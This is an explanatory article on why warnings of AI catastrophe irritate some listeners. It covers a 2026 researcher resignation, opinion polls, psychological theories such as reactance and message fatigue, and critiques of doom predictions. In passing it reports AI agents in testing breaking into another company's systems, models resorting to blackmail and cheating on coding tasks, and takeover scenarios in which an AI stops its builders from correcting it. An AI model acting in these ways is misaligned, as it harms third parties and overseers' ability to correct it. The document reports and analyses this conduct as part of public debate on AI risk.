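# Why warnings of catastrophe annoy some listeners, and how to speak with sceptical audiences

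## What does annoyance with catastrophic warnings look like?

A warning of catastrophe is a public claim that a technology or trend could kill or ruin a very large number of people. Epidemiologists, climate scientists and nuclear physicists have given such warnings, and many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers joined them in the 2020s. Some listeners are frightened, some argue back, and others get annoyed, more with the warning or the person giving it than with the danger. Psychologists have studied this annoyance for decades, mostly in health campaigns and later in climate communication, but research on AI warnings is much newer.

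Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill or ruin a very large number of people. Existential risk is a narrower term for the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild.

### The episode of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. He wrote on X that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". CBS News reproduced the posts in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The thread drew more than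 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon said he had left before any of his shares vested.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their builders intend), publicly replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This was his own estimate, not the company's, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human.

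Coxon and Hubinger are warning about future AI systems, not today's chatbots. Coxon told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, and Hubinger called the risk from present models low. They fear that AI systems will take over more of the work of building AI, with each generation speeding up the next, until people can no longer supervise the results. If such a system has aims that its builders did not intend, it may be able to stop them from correcting it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes this sudden takeover as the conventional picture and compares it with a slower one, "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand economic, cultural and political decisions to machines until they cannot take them back. Jedlička finds the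 slow version implausible as written because it leaves out the opposition that it would provoke. Coxon also has a more specific complaint about competition, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He says that researchers inside the companies see the hazard but carry on because they believe that a rival would move faster if they stopped.

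Other well-known researchers backed the warning. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. But Jedlička notes that prominent experts' outlooks range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic.

The British science writer Philip Ball responded on 14 September in the magazine The New World with *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026). He thought that Coxon and Hubinger both acted in good faith, but he scorned the evidence and the journalists who did not challenge it. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might come about, Coxon pointed to an incident in July, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Ball thought the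 interviewer should have replied, "That's all you've got?" Hubinger's percentage seemed to him "plucked out of thin air". He argued that fraud, deepfakes and the generation of child abuse images needed laws now, and that talk of extinction could serve as a smokescreen for them.

Ball made the case at greater length in Prospect, where he called the warnings "nothing new" and listed predecessors going back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He also used the word "doomers", an often dismissive label for people who think an AI catastrophe is likely.

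An editor may well have written the headline with "stupid" and "annoying" in it, but the text has a similar tone. Ball is a useful case because he is annoyed and has reasons, and the two are hard to separate. Hubinger could answer one complaint by publishing how he arrived at his number. Ball also complains that apocalyptic claims always win the most clicks, that broadcasters defer to anybody who works in the industry, and that the same warning is made again and again. Those complaints are about how people discuss the risk, and they would stand even if 10% were exactly right. Ball more or less concedes this in Prospect when he writes that the real counter-argument concerns the framing and not the probabilities.

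### What annoyance is not

Reasoned disagreement is about the claim itself, and it can be calm. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reported that computer-security experts looked at the same incidents that alarmed Coxon and concluded that the incidents call for tighter oversight, not panic. Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who similarly blamed the break-in on poor security because OpenAI's engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. More evidence could persuade people who hold this view. A worse incident with the safeguards on would count against it, and they could say so without embarrassment.

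Fear is directed at the danger. When the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Her fright was part of what irritated Ball, who cites the exchange in Prospect as an example of what is wrong with the coverage.

An indifferent listener may accept the claim and still give it little weight. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6% of the whole sample named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. The title's "don't care" is probably an overstatement, since a voter can worry about AI and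 still put prices and health care first. Ball, by contrast, cares a good deal about AI and wrote two articles about it.

Fatigue is weariness from hearing too much, and it is the hardest of these reactions to document. The closest thing to a measurement comes from YouGov (2026), which asked 1,099 American adults in the spring, "Which of the following describes how you feel about advances in artificial intelligence (AI)?" Respondents could choose several words from a list, and 14% chose "overwhelmed" and 11% "indifferent". But people can feel overwhelmed by the technology without being tired of the warnings. Annoyed listeners, unlike weary ones, are still paying attention and often want to answer. That urge may come partly from reactance, the anger people feel when they sense that somebody is trying to restrict what they may choose or think.

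### How common is doubt?

No published poll appears to measure annoyance with AI warnings. YouGov's list included "skeptical", which 38% chose, but not "annoyed". The question was also about advances in AI, and someone can be sceptical of the industry's promises without doubting the danger. So the polls can measure only how many people doubt the risk.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In an early poll, 70% of American voters agreed with nearly the same sentence, and 76% believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, including 75% of Democrats and 78%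 of Republicans. Questions that invite people to agree with a statement tend to inflate agreement, so these figures are a generous baseline.

The fullest American figures for autumn 2026 come from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and from a survey of 2,064 adults that the firm Public First ran for Politico in the week after Coxon's resignation. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported the shares of worried people in the Politico survey, and 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reported the shares of doubters second-hand. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports a newer poll of 1,800 Russian adults.

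| Poll | Question, in substance | Worried | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, US, released 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 73% (38% very, 35% somewhat) | 25% (14% not so concerned, 11% not at all) |
| Politico and Public First, US, 13–15 September | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% (17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate) | 22% (15% very small, 7% none) |
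| Naked Science and Russian Field, Russia, 3–6 November | Are fears that AI will slip out of human control justified or exaggerated? | 59% (18% definitely justified, 41% rather justified) | 31% (24% rather exaggerated, 7% definitely exaggerated) |

Roughly a quarter of Americans doubt the risk when a pollster asks about it directly, and closer to one in ten doubt it firmly. The Russian question comes closest to measuring annoyance, because calling a fear "exaggerated" also judges the people who express it. That question produced the most doubt, but the wording may not be the reason, since the country and the danger named also differed. Russians under 30 were the most likely to call the fears exaggerated, at 41%, compared with 24% of those over 60.

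The percentages of people who are worried need more careful interpretation than the percentages who are doubtful. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. That is less than half of Quinnipiac's 73%, but the two results do not conflict, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can be very concerned about it without calling it high. The response options also affect the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is available. All five surveys still found more Americans negative about AI than positive.

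People who accept the danger don't necessarily put it first either. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) described a Chapman University survey, using data from the spring, in which AI "harming the political process" ranked third among Americans' fears. Ball's priorities are therefore not unusual, even if his tone is sharper than most.

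Doubt does not seem to have grown overall since 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The "more concerned" share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by the summer of 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI might end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. At the end of this period, President Trump called the warnings a "hoax". Any irritation that three years of warnings caused among conservatives did not lower their overall level of concern, though some may have become more concerned and others less.

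### Terms for reading the experiments

Polls measure opinion at one moment, so researchers run experiments to learn whether a warning changes anybody's mind. A few terms come up in nearly all of these experiments.

Researchers randomly assign some participants to read the warning and the rest, the **control group**, to read something unrelated or nothing. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the warning is the likely cause.

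A **before-and-after survey** repeats a question after a message, but without a control group it cannot separate the effect of the message from that of other events in between. For example, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, in which 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The rise may have been caused by Coxon, by the news of runaway agents at OpenAI, or by AI companies' calls for a slowdown, which 69% of respondents had followed. With 1,277 people in the September sample, the three-point rise could also be noise.

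**Effect size** is how big a difference the message made. Researchers give it in percentage points, or they divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. Suppose readers of a warning average 55 on a 100-point scale of concern, the control group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 25. The effect size is (55 − 50) / 25 = 0.2, which is small by convention. In a large enough study, even a trivial effect will be statistically significant, which means only that chance alone would rarely produce it.

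The last distinction is between what people say they would do (**stated intention**) and what they do (**behaviour**). Most experiments on messages measure stated intention, often minutes after participants finish reading. The gap between the two can be wide. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News in which 53% of American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of those who had used AI chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful.

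## Why does a warning irritate some listeners?

Psychologists have proposed at least six explanations for why a warning annoys some listeners. The evidence is uneven, and very little of it comes from warnings about AI. Most of the experimenters used messages about health, car use, meat or climate change, so applying their results to a listener like Philip Ball takes some guesswork.

### Reactance

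The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat*, a handbook chapter, traces the theory to two assumptions: people believe they are free to do certain things, and they often want a freedom back when somebody threatens or removes it. They can react this way even over a freedom they never much wanted. A man with no interest in motorcycles may still be annoyed when his doctor forbids him to ride one.

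*When communication meets reactance*, a post on the University of Hamburg blog Climate Matters, includes freedom of thought as well as action in its definition of reactance. The reaction begins when a listener takes a message as interference. The listener then gets angry, looks for counterarguments, and regains some sense of control by resisting the message.

Researchers can't observe reactance directly, and they took a long time to settle on what to measure. In 2005 the communication scholars James Dillard and Lijiang Shen used messages about flossing and drinking to compare several possibilities, including that reactance is anger, a set of hostile thoughts, or both working separately. The model that fitted their data best treated anger and negative thoughts as a single intertwined reaction, which made people less willing to accept the advice. Because anger and counterarguments arrive together,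 a listener who raises objections may also be angry, but that anger doesn't show that the objections are bad.

Some wordings provoke this reaction more than others. *An explication of the reactance processing model* describes an experiment in which 550 college students read printed messages recommending exercise or sunscreen. The messages varied in whether they stated their advice explicitly, whether they used vivid language, and how strongly they threatened the reader's choice. Vivid language and choice-threatening language both produced reactance, separately and together, but explicit advice did not. Apparently, a speaker can say plainly what people should do without provoking reactance, but phrases like "you must" or "no sensible person would refuse" do provoke it.

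Whose behaviour the speaker wants to change also matters. Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks (2023), in *Is it Up to Me or Them?*, gave 623 people an online article about cutting the climate impact of transport. Some versions asked readers to change how they travelled, and others asked for new policies. The researchers also varied how forcefully the article insisted on the need to act. Readers of the personal appeal felt a greater threat to their freedom, argued back more and supported the recommendations less than readers of the policy appeal. Forceful wording also increased the sense of threat.

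That result is mildly encouraging for people who warn about AI, because they mostly ask for laws and treaties and seldom for changes to listeners' daily lives. The freedom at stake is more often the listener's freedom to make up their own mind. A speaker who suggests that anyone who understands the subject must agree threatens that freedom, even if the speaker asks only for a new regulator.

A message can be frightening without being bossy, and researchers have tested the effects of the two separately. *Climate Change Doom Communication From a Fear Appeal Perspective* reports two experiments, with 154 and 368 participants, in which people read either high-threat or low-threat messages about climate change. The high-threat readers showed no more reactance, scepticism or avoidance than the others, and were no more willing to act or to accept climate policies. These samples are fairly small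 for a finding of no difference, because an experiment with 368 people split evenly between two messages would usually detect an effect size of 0.3 but would often miss one of 0.1.

The finding is still hard to reconcile with the one about vivid language, but the two research teams may have varied different things. Vividness is a matter of style, and a writer can describe a severe threat in flat prose. Pressure on the reader's choice caused reactance in both the sunscreen and the transport experiments, but I would not conclude from this that every "everyone dies" headline causes it.

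### Implied moral reproach

Some people annoy others by refusing on principle to do what everybody else does. *Do-Gooder Derogation* (Minson and Monin, 2011) describes an earlier experiment by Monin and two colleagues in which the task was to pick the culprit from a line-up of burglary suspects. The evidence pointed to the only African American in the line-up. Participants who only watched preferred a person who refused to choose and called the task offensive, but participants who had already accused the Black suspect themselves disliked that person.

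Minson and Monin think that people who refuse to do something because it is wrong implicitly accuse others, even if they say nothing. Their refusal implies that the act is wrong for everyone else too. Most people care about being decent, so the implied criticism hurts, and they defend themselves by thinking less of the person who refused.

To test this on a real group, the researchers asked 47 students who were not vegetarians for the first three words that came to mind about vegetarians. Nearly half (47%) gave at least one negative word, such as "self-righteous" or "annoying". The students also rated how moral vegetarians and non-vegetarians were, on a scale from −3 to +3, and guessed how vegetarians would rate the two groups. On average, they rated vegetarians 0.32 points higher than non-vegetarians, but expected vegetarians to see a gap of 2.89 points. The bigger the gap a student expected,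 the more negative their words were (a correlation of −0.52). The researchers did not ask vegetarians what they thought, so the students may have been reacting to contempt that was largely imaginary.

A correlation doesn't show whether the dislike or the expected contempt came first. In a second study, 255 non-vegetarian students rated vegetarians on ten traits, and a randomly chosen group first answered four questions about morality, including how vegetarians would judge them. That group rated vegetarians more negatively, at 3.79 against 3.62 for the rest on a seven-point scale where higher meant more negative, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

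The same group was slightly less favourable to eating meat, at 4.92 against 5.15, though the difference was not statistically significant. Minson and Monin suggest that these students had already dealt with the threat by rating vegetarians lower, and so had less need to defend meat. If they are right, a listener can be rude about the person giving a warning while coming closer to agreeing with it. However, this was an unexpected result in one study, which is too little evidence to base a campaign on.

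Later studies have extended the finding, but still only with food and animals. In *Non-Speciesist Language Conveys Moral Commitments to Animals and Evokes Do-Gooder Derogation*, Leach and Dhont ran three studies in which 1,409 British adults judged speakers who called an animal "someone" instead of "something". Meat-eaters, and even some kinds of vegetarian, were less keen to get to know these speakers, and meat-eaters also saw them as less compassionate. Judge, Fernando and Tan reported in a 2019 conference poster, *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities*, that people expected more reproach from a vegan who talked about moral duty than from one who talked about consequences.

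People who build AI have more reason to feel accused by a warning about it than members of the public who only use a chatbot. When Coxon resigned in protest, his former colleagues were in much the same position as the participants who had already accused the suspect. PauseAI is a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI. Its guide *The difficult psychology of existential risk* quotes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who was slow to take the danger seriously and found it hard on the ego to accept that decades of his work might threaten humanity. But not everyone who builds AI reacts this way. Hubinger works at Anthropic and publicly agreed with Coxon.

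### Solution aversion

A listener may also dislike what the speaker wants to do about the danger. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) proposes that people work backwards from an unwelcome remedy to doubts about the problem. Campbell told Duke Today that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem" (*Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently*, 2014). For example, a listener may hear that the climate is warming and that the answer is a tax. If the tax offends the listener's political values, the easiest way to avoid it is to decide that the warming is exaggerated.

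In the best-known of their four studies, Republicans and Democrats read the same statement about global warming from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Some participants also read about government regulation as a remedy, while others read about technological innovation in a free market. According to The NESS (2014), a sceptics' blog, 55% of Republicans agreed with the science in the free-market version, compared with 22% in the regulation version.

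Conservatives are not the only people who do this. In the fourth study, Campbell and Kay asked about violence by home intruders. Supporters of gun control rated the problem as more serious when the suggested remedy fitted their views than when it involved looser gun laws. Supporters of gun rights showed the opposite pattern, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

A gap of 33 percentage points is large for a change of a few sentences, but Campbell and Kay claim only that solution aversion *may partly* explain Republican doubts. A more charitable explanation is that the Republicans may have distrusted the source. Someone who wants a carbon tax has a motive to make warming sound worse, and a reader who notices that motive may reasonably trust the accompanying claims less. The percentages alone are not enough to distinguish this distrust from wishful thinking.

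Many people who warn about AI want a pause in development, strict licensing or an international treaty. Someone who distrusts government could easily dislike all three and conclude that the danger is invented. Researchers could test this by giving people the same warning but proposing regulation to half of them and a market remedy, such as compulsory insurance, to the rest. A dislike of regulation can't explain much of Ball's annoyance, though, because he wants new AI laws now.

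### Group identity

Campbell told VICE News that solution aversion comes from a person's own ideology and not from belonging to a party. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, gives more importance to belonging. On some subjects, he argues, an opinion shows which side a person is on. One voter's opinion of climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but a voter who holds the wrong opinion can lose the respect of friends and colleagues. People therefore have a reason to process evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing, which Kahan calls identity-protective reasoning. A warning irritates them when accepting it would mean siding with the other camp.

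His most striking experiment used a small table of numbers. Some participants were told that the table showed how patients' rashes responded to a skin cream, while others saw the same kind of figures labelled as data on gun bans and crime. The obvious reading was wrong, and participants had to compare proportions to get the right answer. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream version, but on the gun control version they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. The two political camps were therefore furthest apart among the most numerate people, who seemed to use their skill selectively.

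Critics have challenged both the interpretation and the result. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand point out that members of rival parties differ in their prior beliefs as well as their loyalties. Even an unbiased person with good reason to think that gun bans work will look harder at a table that suggests otherwise. Tappin, Rand and Michael Stagnaro tested a large, representative sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Opinion on many risks clearly does divide along party lines, but the idea that the cleverest people are the most biased now looks doubtful.

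AI has been an unusual case because liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023, and the gap in YouGov's figures opened only later, as liberal concern rose. Identity-protective reasoning could produce that pattern if opinions about AI have become a sign of political identity, but so could solution aversion or liberals' distrust of a government that called the warnings a hoax.

Labels like "doomer" may speed up the process. PauseAI complains that critics describe people who worry about AI as a cult, as racists, or as part of an industry plot to hype its products. It also concedes that outsiders can find the AI safety field's jargon almost unreadable. Outsiders who hear both the labels and the jargon could well decide that the warning comes from a group they don't belong to, and stop listening before they hear the argument.

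### Avoiding thoughts of death

Campaigners often prefer the simpler explanation that people reject the warning because they cannot bear it. According to PauseAI, most people first respond to the subject with "a mix of ridicule, denial and disbelief", and the mind protects people from thoughts of their own death. On this view, dismissing the person who gives the warning is easier than accepting it. PauseAI therefore tells its supporters to be patient with people who are in denial.

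Terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s, may explain some of this irritation. According to the theory, people know they will die, and their culture comforts them by making them feel part of something meaningful that will outlast them. Reminders of death should therefore make them cling to their culture's values and turn against people who challenge those values. A warning of human extinction would be a severe reminder, and it would also take away the comfort of believing that something will carry on.

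In the classic 1994 experiment, American participants imagined either their own death or something harmless, such as watching television. They then judged two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. Those who had thought about death favoured the patriotic essay more strongly. Many similar studies followed. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Burke and colleagues pooled the published results and found an average effect of 0.82, which is large by the usual conventions.

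The reported effect was probably far too large. The blog Replication Index points out that hardly any of the published effects fall below zero. Small studies are noisy, so if the true effect were modest, some of them should have found effects below zero by chance. Researchers most likely did not publish those results.

*Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, describes a much bigger test, in which 21 laboratories across the United States repeated the 1994 experiment with more than 2,200 participants. About half of the labs followed a procedure that the team had worked out with several of the original researchers, and the others designed their own from the published article. The team wanted to know whether expert advice helps a replication succeed, but they could not find out because neither group found the effect. *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, by Hoogeveen, Berkhout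 and colleagues, gives the overall effect size as 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17). Even the top of that range is about a fifth of the earlier average.

Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski defended the theory, arguing that the project's plan required at least 40 participants in each condition and that some labs had fallen short. When they analysed only the labs that met this standard, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen and colleagues then reanalysed the data under 45 combinations of rules for including labs and participants. They used Bayesian methods, which can distinguish evidence that an effect is absent from a lack of evidence, and most of their analyses favoured there being no effect. The timing may have affected the results, because the labs collected their data around the 2016 presidential election, an unusual time to measure patriotism. But *Mortality salience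 effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* also reports failed replications with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans.

There is weak support for one part of the theory, that a reminder of death makes people think slightly more about death. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, asked more than 3,400 students at 22 labs in 11 countries to write about either their own death or dental pain. The students then completed word fragments such as "GRA_ _", which could become "grave" or "grape". Those who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words, out of a possible six. Klein and colleagues could not reproduce the next step in the theory, in which the reminder leads people to defend their culture.

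Rife and colleagues also found that students produced more death-related words immediately after the writing task than after a pause. Many terror management researchers believed the opposite, that people first push thoughts of death away and the thoughts return only after a delay. The data came from students during the COVID-19 pandemic, which limits how far the finding generalises, but they do not support the idea that people instantly suppress the thought of dying.

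Some people may still reject AI warnings out of fear. Bengio suspected that he had not wanted to think about the danger. But campaigners should not present sceptics' denial as an established psychological fact, and the polls, in which most Americans say they are worried, do not fit well with PauseAI's description of how most people react. Denial is also a tempting diagnosis because no answer can refute it, since a calm reply and an angry one both look like denial.

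### Message fatigue

People can tire of a message they once accepted. *Revisiting the psychometric properties of the message fatigue scale* defines message fatigue as an unpleasant state that follows long and excessive exposure to similar messages. It differs from information overload, which comes from too much varied or conflicting information. A tired listener thinks there is nothing left to learn and resents hearing the message again.

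Researchers usually measure fatigue with a questionnaire that So and colleagues published in 2017. People rate how far they agree with statements about having heard enough of a subject and being bored or worn out by it. In early tests with messages on safe sex and obesity, people with higher scores tended to find the messages more annoying and to avoid them more. In an experiment on obesity messages, they also paid less attention to a new message and argued against it more. Fatigue can therefore lead to counterarguments, and an observer might mistake it for reactance.

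Across 18 pooled results from 24,236 people, the correlation between fatigue and the outcomes that campaigners want, such as healthier intentions, was −0.25. The relationship is modest and its cause is uncertain. *No more messages*, a systematic review, covers 35 studies, of which 16 were surveys and only seven were experiments. A survey respondent who never believed in vaccines may well say that he is sick of hearing about them, in which case his disbelief caused the fatigue. Thirteen of the studies were also about COVID-19, and few people will ever hear as much about AI as they heard about the pandemic in 2020.

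Most people hear about AI risk through the news, and hardly anyone through an organised campaign. Gurr and Metag (2023) treat prolonged news coverage of an issue as a key source of fatigue. How quickly the irritation builds is less clear. Skurka and Keating (2024), in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, observe that theories of repetition have largely failed to specify how negative reactions develop over time.

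Fatigue fits Ball's reaction better than most other explanations, since "nothing new" was one of his main complaints. But a warning can be repetitive because nobody has dealt with the danger, and "nothing new" may also be a fair comment on the evidence.

### Telling the explanations apart

Explaining why someone rejects a warning does not show whether the warning is true. People can be irritated by a true warning, such as a preachy doctor's about smoking, or by a false one, such as a street preacher's that the world will end this week. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a claim by its source instead of by the reasons for it. Someone who responds to Ball by explaining why he objects still has not explained where Hubinger's 10% came from.

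These explanations also apply to people who believe warnings. The gun-control supporters in Campbell and Kay's study judged a problem more serious when they liked the remedy, and people who already distrust technology companies may accept a warning about AI too easily. Group loyalty can also keep people worried because their friends are.

One person can have several of these reactions, but Dillard, Meczkowski and Yang (2018), in *Defensive Reactions to Threatening Health Messages*, remark that surprisingly few studies have examined how defensive reactions relate to one another. The table below therefore offers suggestions, not a tested diagnostic tool. Its remarks are invented, and each could equally come from someone with a good argument. Each change in the last column should affect one kind of irritation more than the others. If only better evidence would make a difference, the listener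 simply disagrees.

| Explanation | What a listener might say | What would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Reactance | "Don't tell me what I have to think." | The irritation fades when the speaker makes the same claim but leaves the conclusion to the listener. |
| Implied moral reproach | "They think they're better than the rest of us." | It is strongest in people who build or profit from AI, and it fades when the speaker admits to doing the same. |
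| Solution aversion | "This is just an excuse for more regulation." | The listener finds the danger more believable when the speaker proposes a different remedy. |
| Group identity | "That's what those people always say." | The listener accepts the same claim and the same remedy from someone on their own side. |
| Avoiding thoughts of death | "I don't want to hear about it." | The listener tolerates warnings of severe but non-lethal harm and recoils only when death comes up. |
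| Message fatigue | "Not this again." | The listener reacted mildly the first time, and a long break or new information restores their interest. |

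## When is the annoyance justified?

Critics of AI warnings mostly complain that earlier predictions of doom failed, that nobody can test the new ones, that people profit from making them, that they distract from present harms, or that other problems matter more. These complaints can justify annoyance without being much evidence about the size of the danger. For example, a company that advertises its product by calling it deadly deserves some irritation even if the product is deadly.

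### Earlier predictions of doom failed

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, makes the fullest version of this complaint in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He finds no widespread fear that technology would end civilisation until after the First World War, but nearly always one since then. British politicians of the 1930s expected bombers to wipe out European civilisation. After 1950 people feared that "cobalt bombs" would make the whole Earth radioactive, and in the 1980s they feared that soot from burning cities would block out the sun. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned of exhausted resources and poisonous waste. Fears about global warming came next, followed by fears about AI.

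Landau-Taylor thinks these scares all develop in much the same way. Scholars describe something that would destroy civilisation if taken to its extreme, and they are usually right within their stated assumptions. Some then sketch how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions but keeping the caveats. Activists, journalists and novelists pass the story on without the caveats. The public waits 20 or 30 years and loses interest, often without anyone refuting the original argument. He considers the step from "possible" to "soon" unjustified each time, and thinks the graphs and expert surveys about AI mostly reflect a shared feeling that the time is near.

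Other critics count the failures. The Social Science Research Council's Just Tech cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, most of them religious. Suppose a listener knew nothing about AI except that 200 such predictions had failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives the next one a chance of (0 + 1) / (200 + 2), or about 0.5%. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is at least 20 times higher, so the listener may reasonably ask what evidence justifies the difference. But the 0.5% is only a starting point, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, and failed religious predictions tell us little about AI.

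In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked a cruder version of the argument on Astral Codex Ten, in which critics cite one false alarm, such as an old panic about coffee, and conclude that AI will be fine too. He compares this to reasoning that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish. To make a stronger case, critics would have to show that people worry needlessly more often than they ignore real dangers such as tobacco and leaded petrol, and Alexander doubts that anybody has counted. Critics who look for false alarms will also certainly find some. Alexander admits that his own side does something similar. For example, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who warns about AI, has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one.

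Landau-Taylor's argument is better than the one about coffee, because he describes a process that repeats. But he also chose his cases, and some are poor examples of a false alarm. By his own account, most wealthy countries ordered industry to clean up its waste in the 1970s, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Those dangers shrank at least partly because people acted on the warnings. The millennium bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, may be a similar case, since programmers spent years fixing it before 2000. But one reader of Astral Codex Ten recalled that roughly half of small businesses had done nothing about it, and he still did not know why they suffered so little.

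The inventions that critics cite are also poor comparisons for AI. Victorian doctors thought the jolting of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers of the 1880s feared electrocution by overhead wires, but neither group expected humanity to die out. In 2008 a few outsiders claimed that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, but physicists agreed it was safe. AI researchers have not agreed that AI is safe, and some of the best known are giving the warnings.

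Many of the warnings that people now laugh at were partly right. In *The doomers were right*, the blogger algon33 observes that machines did put textile workers out of work and that coffee houses did breed revolutions. The people who gave those warnings underestimated the benefits, which algon33 thinks outweighed the losses. That reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, which would leave nobody to enjoy the benefits.

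Landau-Taylor concedes that technology's power to destroy keeps growing, and that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits. His history therefore justifies asking for the missing steps in an argument, but not ignoring the argument. It also justifies some annoyance with people who make their own caveats easy to miss. One group of forecasters titled their scenario *AI 2027*, and later had to add a note explaining that 2027 was only their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032.

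### Nobody can test the claims

Landau-Taylor complains that careful forecasters speak only of possibilities, so that events never prove them wrong. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, develop this complaint into an argument about evidence. They attack *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will produce AIs with preferences very unlike ours, and that once such AIs are more powerful than humans, they will kill everyone as a side effect of getting what they want.

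Barnett and colleagues want a theory that also makes predictions about present systems, not evidence from a superintelligence that does not exist yet. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of such a theory. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares do list six kinds of bad behaviour that they think a theory of "alien drives" would predict. For example, one model resorted to blackmail, another regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a third called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are distinctly human. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares discount a chatbot's good behaviour because developers trained the chatbot to seem friendly. They compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies is planning to poison the office.

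Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's comparison between training an AI and evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts all the network's internal settings directly, so they expect behaviour to match training much more closely.

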